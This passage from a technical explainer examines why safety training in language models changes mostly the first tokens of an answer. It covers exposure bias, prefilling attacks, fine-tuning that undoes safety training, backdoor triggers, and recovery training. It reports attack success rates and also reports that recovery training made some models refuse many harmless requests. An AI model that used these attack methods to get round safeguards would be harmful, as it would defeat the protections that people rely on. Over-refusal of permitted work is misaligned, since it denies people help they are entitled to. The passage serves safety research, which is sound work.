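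They also prove that no sum of token-wise losses can avoid this growth, because for any such loss there is a target for which $C$ is at least proportional to $T$. However, the proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike real language models. In its example, the best available model is also at a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the target, which is still almost nothing when multiplied by $T$. The theorem therefore shows that the ratio must grow, but not that the resulting error is ever large. The examples in which the log loss leads to large errors, like the one with models A and B, are separate results about that loss alone.

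The growth is avoidable in principle. A method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, achieves a constant $C$ by taking the ratio of the probabilities that two candidate models give to each complete training text. It passes this ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so one badly predicted text can't outweigh hundreds of good ones. In the example, it would pick A at either length. This sequence-level objective takes a lot of computation, because training has to find the model that does best against the candidate that competes best with it, instead of minimising a single loss. Rohatgi and colleagues call it impractical for general models.

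A faster method may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ nearly constant for a simplified family of language models in which only the last layer is trainable, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. Their proof doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for which $C$ grows at an intermediate rate, such as the square root of the length. They also give an algorithm for a vocabulary of two tokens that divides $C$ by any chosen constant. It learns the text in chunks of several tokens, and its running time rises steeply with the size of the chunks.

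If the best available model has a squared distance of one in a million from a harmless target, its average risk of harm is at most one in a million. If $C$ equals the length and we ignore constants, the bound for the model that training finds is one in 2,000 for 500-token answers and one in 200 for 5,000-token answers. Only the bound for 500-token answers meets a tolerance of one in a thousand.

### What experiments found

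Tianxing He and colleagues tested for exposure bias by comparing how a model continues human-written text and its own. If a model's own mistakes make its later text worse, it should write better after a human prefix than after its own, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it human-written and model-written prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, and scored the next 20 tokens. Human prefixes improved automatic scores for quality and diversity by about 1% or less, and the gain did not grow with prefix length. Crowd workers also rated the continuations on a scale from 0 to 5. Human prefixes raised their ratings by about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the context, again with no clear trend as prefixes got longer.

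He and colleagues also deliberately shuffled the words of human prefixes, which made the quality score 6 to 10% worse than with intact prefixes. Most of this effect faded when they let the model write for a while before scoring its text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass the test perfectly, since no prefix could mislead it.

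Schmidt disputes the concept of exposure bias more than the size of the effect. A model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so there is no reason to train on generated prefixes if only likelihood matters. In Schmidt's view, exposure bias is a failure to generalise by some other measure (harm is one example) that researchers usually leave unstated.

Arora and colleagues used longer texts and a different measure than He and colleagues, and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested the small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the target. GPT-2 continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens up to a length of 512 tokens. At each position, they measured how far GPT-2's next-token distribution was from the stand-in's. They then compared the total with what it would be if GPT-2's error rate were the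 same as on human prefixes.

| How GPT-2 chose its tokens | Excess error on its own text |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable partial texts) | 70% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% |
| Plain sampling | 39% |
| Sampling with extra randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

The total error grew almost with the square of the length. Perplexity, the standard test score, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on human prefixes but only 0.40 with the error per token on GPT-2's own text, so it did not reveal this growth. The amount of repetition also depended on how tokens were chosen. About 90% of the four-token sequences in greedy text were repeats, compared with 19% under plain sampling and 3% in human text. Since all these methods use the same model, the prefixes it generated must account for the difference.

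The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Arora and colleagues found that error grew quadratically, but by a modest amount. An excess of 70% means 1.7 times the error without accumulation, compared with 512 times in the worst case. They also found that the excess grows roughly in proportion to length. At that rate, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5% at 60 tokens, the longest prefix for which He and colleagues report results. That is not far above the 1 to 3% that He and colleagues measured, though the comparison is rough because the two studies use different measures. The stand-in may also score repetitive text unreliably, because such text was rare in its training data.

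Newer tests show that long outputs remain harder, though they don't isolate the cause. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on tasks with a fixed procedure, such as tracing a route through a list of city connections, at output lengths of about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 29.7 to 20.7 and then to 5.3. A model of the same size trained in step-by-step reasoning started higher, at 51.6, and fell to 24.6 and 7.5. Models made more mistakes in the later parts of their outputs, which is consistent with exposure bias. But later steps also depend on more earlier information, and on several tasks an answer with a single mistake received no credit. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date.

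None of these experiments looked for rare harm, which would hardly move their average scores.

### Does a 1% error rate ruin long answers?

A popular argument assumes that the error rate stays constant as the text gets longer. If each token is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, a 100-token text is entirely right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is 0.004%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to Yann LeCun, who concluded that models that generate text one token at a time are doomed for long outputs.

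The calculation is correct, but its assumptions do not fit the data well. If errors occurred at a constant rate, Llama-3.1-8B's score of 29.7 at 500 tokens would imply a score below 1 at four times the length, but it scored 20.7. Averaging over different tasks makes this comparison less exact, since easy tasks can keep the average up, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models also revise earlier statements as they generate text, so a wrong token does not necessarily ruin the output.

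Arbuzov and colleagues replace the single error rate with two. A few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, carry the risk, and the surrounding text almost determines the rest. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the probability that everything is right is about

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If a text has 1,000 tokens, and the error rate is 1% for 50 key tokens and 0.001% for the other 950, the key tokens are all correct with probability 60.5% and the others with probability 99.1%. About 60% of such texts therefore contain no errors.

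As evidence, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and others in which changing 5 to 10% of the tokens was enough to flip a model's decision. These findings make it plausible that tokens differ greatly in importance, but they do not show that errors on the less important tokens are harmless. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

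The prediction for longer texts depends on how fast $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, because even a book contains a limited number of critical decisions. Extending the example to 10,000 tokens shows how strongly the prediction depends on this assumption.

| Growth of the number of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Texts entirely right |
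|---|---|---|
| Stops at 50 | 50 | 55% |
| With the square root of length | 158 | 19% |
| In proportion to length | 500 | 0.6% |

The evidence they cite is percentages of tokens, which if anything suggests the last row, where the decay is still exponential but about twenty times slower. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect tasks to differ. Accumulated error has an upper bound when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, and a lower bound when tokens depend on each other across the whole text.

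The two-rate reply is a good answer to the claim that long correct texts are impossible. It gives much weaker support to a promise that harm never occurs, mainly because that promise requires a far lower failure rate. A 60% success rate is useful for a mathematics problem, especially since wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking the majority answer of several samples raised accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. With harm, extra samples make failure more likely, because a single harmful answer breaks the promise.

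An error rate that is negligible for correctness can be far too high for safety. Suppose any error in the 1,000-token example could lead to harm. To keep the total risk from the 50 key tokens at 0.1%, their error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.002%. Even if the key tokens had no errors, the other 950 tokens would contribute a risk of 0.95%, more than nine times that limit.

Most errors do not lead to harm. A refusal with a wrong word in it is still a refusal, and a random slip will not produce working burglary instructions, which take many suitable tokens in a row. The tokens that matter for harm are probably those at which an answer can turn from refusing to complying, and there may be only one or two of them. Having so few makes random errors less likely to cause harm, but even with a single such token, an error rate of 1% means a risk of up to 1%. Once the model has started to comply,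 the coherence that keeps long texts correct can also keep a harmful answer going. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the same effect for factual errors, where the model continues fluently and consistently with its mistake. If only a few tokens decide whether an answer is harmful, an attacker needs to control only those tokens.

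## Why does safety training change mostly the first few tokens?

If a few tokens decide whether an answer is harmful, safety training could work by changing only those tokens. Measurements suggest that it does mainly change a model's predictions at the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment. Most of the several competing explanations rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

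### Where trained and untrained models differ

To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer their 330 harmful requests. At each position $k$, a safety-trained model and its pretrained version both read the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers then computed

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

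and averaged it over the answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

A low divergence at a late position only means that safety training has hardly changed the prediction there. This is a problem because a pretrained model tends to continue a harmful answer when given the start of one.

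A pretrained model also tends to continue a refusal. Qi and colleagues made the pretrained models begin their answers with one of five refusal phrases. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. The phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best for both. Training that only taught the model to begin with this phrase would achieve 97% of the possible reduction for Llama. For Gemma, it would leave 1.0% of answers harmful, slightly fewer than the 2.1% left by the actual safety training.

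*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as an absorbing state, which a text never leaves once it enters. The pretrained models nearly behave this way, but about one in seven answers was still harmful after a plain "I apologize".

Safety training is also easy to undo at the same tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful answers, the loss, its gradient, and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. Six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

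They then tested whether protecting those positions would preserve the safety training. They replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The gradient at each token is the usual one multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta_t$ sets how fast it shrinks. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as before, its weight is 48% at the first position, 2% at the next four and 89% after that.

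| Data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | After usual fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach absolute obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmless summaries of dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |

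The protected model still learned to summarise almost as well as the unprotected one. This is good evidence that the first tokens cause most of the safe behaviour, since later tokens were nearly free to change. But the model wrote all these answers from the beginning, so the test can't show how it would continue a harmful opening.

### Preference data with the endings cut off

Safety training data may also contain most of its information near the start of each answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on preference datasets with each answer cut to its first half or less. It then tested how often each model scored the better of two complete answers higher. The accuracies on safety questions were as follows.

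| Preference dataset | Full answers | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| SHP (answers written by people) | 79.1% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole. Language models wrote the answers in all the datasets except SHP, so the SHP result suggests that this isn't specific to model-written text.

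DPO gave similar results on general quality. Corrected for answer length, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against a standard competitor was 21.5% before DPO, 24.9% after training on full answers, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter had no benefit, with a win rate of 21.1%.

These cuts leave far more than "a few tokens", since a quarter of a 400-token answer is still 100 tokens. But the experiment does show that a reward model can learn to score whole answers fairly well from training on only their beginnings. Such a model might give a high score to an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the requested instructions anyway.

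### Prefixes that training rarely reaches

The simplest explanation for shallow alignment, from Qi and colleagues, is that neither fine-tuning nor RLHF trains a model much on what to do after a harmful opening. This explanation doesn't cover DPO, where the rejected answers can be harmful texts, so the loss includes later tokens that follow harmful prefixes. However, the DPO loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability, so making the opening of the rejected answer very improbable can be enough to make the loss small. Once the total margin between the preferred and rejected answers is large, the gradient shrinks at every position, including those where the model would still continue the harmful answer.

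### A theorem about whole-output scores

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives how much each position contributes to the gradient. The objective is to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[h(x,y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of harm. This is a sequence-level objective, since $h$ judges the complete answer. If it still produces shallow alignment, the cause cannot simply be that developers use per-token losses.

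Fix a prompt, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the answer will turn out harmful, given its first $t$ tokens, if the model writes the rest. Before the first token, this is the ordinary risk $q_0 = q(x)$. At the end, $q_T$ is 0 or 1. The average of $q_t$ over the possible next tokens equals $q_{t-1}$, because the earlier risk already takes all of them into account. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Writing $\Delta_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$ for the change in risk at token $t$ gives

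$$h(x,y) = q(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

The changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of harm, $q(x)(1-q(x))$. Young calls the variance of the change at position $t$, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, the harm information at that position. In the burglary example before safety training, the risk starts at 0.54, and the opening raises it to 0.9 (with probability 0.6) or lowers it to 0. If the opening and the continuation count as one step each, the opening has harm information 0.194 and the continuation has 0.054, so the opening accounts for 78% of the variance.

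To find the gradient, let $g_t = \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make token $t$ more probable. A standard identity from reinforcement learning gives

$$\nabla q(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[h(x,y) \sum_t g_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(q(x) + \sum_s \Delta_s\Big) \sum_t g_t\Big].$$

Most of these products average to zero. For a fixed prefix, $g_t$ has an average of zero, because the probabilities of the next tokens always add up to one. This removes the constant $q(x)$ and every change $\Delta_s$ that came before token $t$. A change that comes after token $t$ also averages to zero, by the martingale property. Only the products with $s = t$ remain:

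$$\nabla q(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t\, g_t\big].$$

A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there affects the risk. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether the answer is harmful, every later $\Delta_t$ is zero, so later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) derives the same gradient formula for robots, with task success in place of harm.

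Young also proves a bound for the case where harm is almost settled. The squared size of a position's contribution to the gradient is at most $I_t$ times a factor for how strongly the predictions respond to the parameters, so a position with little harm information contributes only a small gradient.

### Is shallow alignment really the best solution?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution when harm has a short horizon, meaning that the early tokens settle whether the output is harmful, and that better optimisation would not help. This condition is strict because every continuation has a positive probability, so harm is settled only if no continuation could change the verdict. After "Sure, here's a detailed guide", the model could still refuse. Harm is settled once the answer contains the full instructions, but by then a gradient would be of no use.

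When both harmful and harmless answers remain possible, the optimum of Young's objective is not shallow. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda h(x,y)}$. This lowers the log-odds of harm by $\lambda$ after every prefix that leaves both outcomes possible. With $\lambda = 7$, the overall risk in the burglary example falls from 54% to 0.11%, and the risk after the harmful opening falls from 90% to 0.8%. The optimal model would still write that opening 13% of the time, but then almost always refuse.

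Gradient descent may never get that far. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful opening and $c$ the probability of harm after it, so that the risk is $pc$. If a separate parameter controls the log-odds of each, the derivatives of the risk are

$$p(1-p)\,c \quad\text{for the opening}, \qquad p\,c(1-c) \quad\text{for the continuation}.$$

The two derivatives start at 0.216 and 0.054. If training lowers $p$ to 0.001 and leaves $c$ at 0.9, the second derivative, the one for the continuation, drops to 0.00009, which is 1/600 of its original value. The factor $p$ makes this derivative small when the model rarely reaches the prefix, as Qi and colleagues point out. The factor $c(1-c)$ also makes it small when the model almost always continues in the same way, which is Young's point about harm that is already nearly determined.

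Suppose gradient descent minimises the risk alone, without the KL penalty, and stops when the opening has a probability of 0.001. The risk after the opening then falls from 90% to 64%. If that risk starts at 99%, it falls only to 98.9%, and bringing it down to 50% would mean training until the opening had a probability of around $10^{-44}$. In this example, the training process explains the shallowness much better than the optimum does. Young acknowledges that the theory of the optimum does not describe the path of training.

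The strict theorem applies in one realistic case, when the reward model's score depends only on the opening, even though the rest of the answer can still affect how harmful it is. Later positions then get no gradient from the score, and the optimum leaves them as they were in the base model. The experiments with shortened answers make this case plausible, but they don't show that ordinary reward models work this way.

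Young also assumes that each position has its own parameters. Real models use the same parameters at every position, so a change that helps at the first token can also alter predictions at the hundredth. An appendix to the paper accounts for this and shows that predictions beyond the harm horizon can change, but that these changes are uncorrelated with harm. The proof again requires harm to be fully settled. After a prefix that could still lead to either a harmful or a harmless output, shared parameters could carry over some of the tendency to refuse. To check for this, Young suggests measuring how often the trained model and the base model begin to refuse after the same harmful prefix. A difference in KL divergence alone would not be enough evidence, because it might come from changes in style.

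### Tokens that the model already predicts

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) look at the training texts instead of the harm function. Once a refusal has started, a pretrained model can already predict how it continues, so the rest of the refusal teaches it little. The same holds for the later tokens of a harmful answer. The paper uses the term "autoregressive consistency" for this tendency to continue a text as it began.

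In the formal definition, the pretrained model gives each next token of the training text a probability above $1-\epsilon$ after some position $t_c$. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$. At a probability of 0.99, the size is only 0.01.

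Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared sensitivity of the probabilities to the logits is below $2\epsilon$ at late positions. Under further assumptions about smoothness and step size, they show that the model's late predictions stay close to the pretrained model's throughout fine-tuning or DPO. The argument covers harmful answers as well as refusals, so it may explain why DPO can leave late positions unchanged even when its data include harmful texts.

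Lyu and colleagues' own measurements don't satisfy their main assumption. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities that the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The averages rose steeply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. At 0.5, the bound of $2\epsilon$ is 1, which holds for any set of probabilities. The force on a correct token is still half of its maximum, and a long refusal has hundreds of such tokens. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data support only a softer version of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

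The theorem's limit on step size also makes it hard to apply to successful safety training. Suppose late predictions may change by at most 0.01, and logits at all positions respond equally strongly to changes in the parameters. The limit then allows the log-odds of a refusal at the first token to change by at most 0.2. Raising the refusal rate from 40% to 99.9% requires a change of 7.3. The theorem therefore applies to such training only if early predictions respond far more strongly than late ones, which it does not establish.

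The basic idea could still hold despite these problems. A model may be unsure of the next word in a refusal and still be nearly certain that the refusal will continue. Late tokens then produce gradients, but these mostly change how the model words the refusal. This version is close to Young's because it depends on whether a token affects the risk, not on whether the model can predict that token.

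### Do early tokens get larger gradients?

Bach and colleagues argue that training one token after another favours early positions, whatever the training method. They give two reasons. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies, so their gradients are less diluted. Early tokens are also context for all later predictions, so the model's computations at early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

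The argument about chains doesn't fit today's models well. Under teacher forcing, a transformer processes all positions in parallel, and each prediction passes through the same number of layers and can draw directly on any earlier token. The argument about context is correct that some computations affect many predictions, but this does not make the model learn the early predictions better than the late ones, particularly since all positions share the same parameters. Both arguments would also apply to pretraining, which uses the same kind of loss, yet pretrained models predict late tokens very well.

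As evidence, Bach and colleagues count "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained one. For harmful requests, they found about 45 at the start of an answer and 35 after 15 tokens. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training. However, if the two models' probabilities differ at all, some tokens must be base-favoured, because each model's probabilities add up to one. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. They also compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

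Gradients also don't easily explain the result of an experiment that involved no training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with an identical copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. Both predicted the tokens of answers that the model had written to 500 harmful requests. Their predictions diverged most within the first 10 tokens, and the divergence faded after the 30th. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here". The two copies have the same parameters, so the difference comes entirely from the instruction. Apparently even a model instructed to be safe mostly continues a harmful answer once it has begun.

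### When the decision comes later

*ShallowDefend* (2026) supports Young's idea that safety training acts where the model settles whether the answer will be harmful. It reports on models that first assess the request, then write a token that records their decision, and only then reply. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then gradually vanished. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. If position were the cause, the divergence should have stayed at the first tokens even though these models decide later.

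Diffusion language models start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, not just left to right. *A2D* (2025) found that these models' alignment also fails to persist over the steps of generation, and describes the problem as even more severe than in ordinary models. This counts against explanations based on left-to-right training, but not against Young's formula, which works for any order in which tokens appear one at a time.

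Some training methods do change later tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model that reasons before it answers. Its divergence from the original model stayed high throughout its outputs on safety questions and stayed low on general questions. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss but sorted the training pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. They report that this extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. The loss alone therefore does not determine how far into the output the changes reach, which fits the burglary example, where the result depended on the path training took.

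Even where safety training leaves a model's predictions unchanged, the model's internal state can still carry information about whether the text is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into partly written answers. A linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's internal state at the marker, and the signal grew stronger as the harmful text got longer. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself.

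## Can a model turn back once a harmful answer has begun?

Prefilling directly tests a guarantee that covers every prefix, including openings the model itself would almost never write. A tester writes the first tokens of an answer, lets the model continue, and counts how often the complete answer is harmful. This estimates $q(x, p)$, the risk for a prompt $x$ and a prefix $p$ of the tester's choice, whereas ordinary testing estimates $q(x)$, the risk for the prompt alone.

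### Who can write the start of an answer?

A chat model receives one sequence of tokens: the conversation, then a marker that opens the model's turn. To prefill the answer, the caller adds tokens after this marker. The model then calculates the next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in the sequence distinguishes prefilled tokens from tokens the model sampled, so the model continues from both in the same way.

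Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as making a model start its output in a fixed format. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered it for its Claude models to give "better steerability". In 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment* tested Claude Sonnet 4 with prefilled answers of up to 500 tokens.

A provider can block prefilling on its own servers by rejecting requests that contain a partly written answer. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because whoever runs the model controls its input. That user can also undo the safety training with a little fine-tuning, so resistance to prefilling matters most for hosted models whose users can write the start of an answer but cannot change the parameters.

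The ability to turn back also matters where nobody can prefill, because a model can arrive at a harmful opening in other ways. Some attacks add a string to the request that makes a compliant opening probable, and repeated sampling sometimes produces such an opening by chance. *ShallowDefend* describes a third route, in which an attacker steers a conversation over several turns until a compliant opening is the natural continuation. Prefilling is an easy but imperfect way to simulate all of these, since the supplied text usually comes from a different model and may not resemble what the tested model would have written.

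### Training on answers that change course

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose, recovery training, adds the missing prefixes to the data. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The harmful answer stops after $k$ tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and the refusal follows immediately. For the burglary request, a short example would be "Sure, here's a detailed guide I cannot fulfill your request." The loss is

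$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random length from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ paired with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, so that its behaviour on them stays the same. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. They started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta has not published the process that made it safe.

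Both terms are ordinary per-token losses with teacher forcing. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the loss does not train the model to write them. The only change is that some harmful prefixes now have a weight above zero. In this respect recovery training resembles DAgger. The expert that DAgger needs is easy to replace here because the same refusal fits after almost any harmful prefix. But recovery training takes its prefixes from stored harmful answers, not from what the current model generates.

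To test the result, Qi and colleagues prefilled answers to their 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge what the model wrote.

| Prefilled tokens | Attack success before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The effect is large for so little data. The model's predictions at later positions in harmful answers also moved much further from the pretrained model's, as deeper alignment should produce. Still, the lowest rate in the table is 28 times a tolerance of one in a thousand, and all the tested prefixes fall within the range of lengths used in training.

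Some of the benefit carried over to attacks that do not supply the start of the answer. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that varies the sampling settings.

Recovery training seemed to reduce usefulness only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the recovery-trained model won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That comparison does not focus on harmless requests that look harmful, which a model is most likely to refuse by mistake. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested recovery-trained versions of five models on 50 such requests, using keywords to detect refusals.

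| Model | Harmless requests answered, original | Recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 30% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 26% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% |

Three of the five models became far too cautious. Llama3-8B's score for conversation quality also fell, from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Gemma2-9B kept answering everything but gained little protection. Six prompt-based attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time on average, down from 47.5%. Qwen2.5-14B did well on both counts, with attack success falling from 28.5% to 9.0%. How much recovery training reduces a model's usefulness evidently depends on the model and on how the training is done, and a general measure of helpfulness can fail to detect most of the loss.

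### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young approaches the problem through the objective. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", with which a refusal might begin. Young adds a penalty to the objective that combines expected harm with a KL penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[h(x,y)] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi(R \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

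The middle term is the probability that the next token is not a recovery token, summed over the positions of a harmful text. The texts come from a fixed distribution $Q$, so the penalty still applies to their prefixes after the model stops generating them itself. The coefficient $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty for failing to recover, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can reduce it at later positions.

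The effect at a single prefix has a simple form. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a recovery token under the base model and $p$ its probability after training, and write $\beta$ for $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. Suppose for now that the next token no longer affects harm. The cheapest way to get from $p_0$ to $p$ is to scale the probabilities of all recovery tokens by one factor and those of all other tokens by another. The quantity to minimise is then

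$$\beta(1-p) + p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta.$$

The penalty adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model produces a recovery token one time in a thousand, the formula gives these values.

| Shift in log-odds | Probability of a recovery token | KL cost at this prefix |
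|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 5 | 13% | 0.5 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 nats |
| 13.8 | 99.9% | 6.9 nats |

The required shift is larger when the base model is less likely to turn back. If $p_0$ is one in a million, a shift of 13.8 raises the probability of turning back to only 50%. A discount also weakens the protection quickly. With $\mu = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shift falls to 5 by the 70th token and to 0.07 by the 500th, where it has almost no effect. Without a discount, the shift is the same at every position, but the model has to depart from the base model at each one and may lose some fluency or knowledge.

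The KL values in the table assume that the objective gives the prefix the same weight in the penalty and in the KL term. In the full objective, the KL term averages over text that the model generates, in which harmful prefixes are rare. Young points out that this multiplies the shift by the ratio of the prefix's probability under $Q$ to its probability under the model. If a prefix is a hundred times as probable under $Q$, a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like a shift of 10. The penalty has no effect on a prefix that $Q$ leaves out, so, as in recovery training, it can protect only against harmful prefixes that someone has collected.

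The exact formula applies to prefixes after which harm is already settled, where turning back cannot reduce it. The more useful case is a prefix that can still lead either way. Young shows that the harm term then also contributes, lowering each token's log-probability by $\lambda$ times the risk of harm after that token. If a recovery token brings the risk to 0 and every other token leaves it at 1, the total shift is $\lambda + \beta$.

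The penalty also applies to one token at a time, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the complete text. A model can write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful instructions, so a high probability of a recovery token does not by itself bound $q(x,p)$. Pretrained models tend to continue a refusal once it has started, but this tendency was measured on refusals at the start of an answer, not on refusals that interrupt harmful text. Young reports no experiments and leaves open whether a network of limited size can learn such shifts for all the harmful prefixes it might receive.

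### After 500 harmful tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested whether a model's ability to recover depends on how much of a harmful answer precedes the point where it takes over. The harmful answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. The researchers gave each model the beginning of such an answer and searched the next 50 tokens the model generated for refusal phrases.

On one set of requests, starting the answer with 25 harmful tokens reduced the refusal rate of several open-weight models with ordinary safety training from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often after short prefixes, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

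The following table gives the refusal rates of different versions of Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, on four sets of harmful requests.

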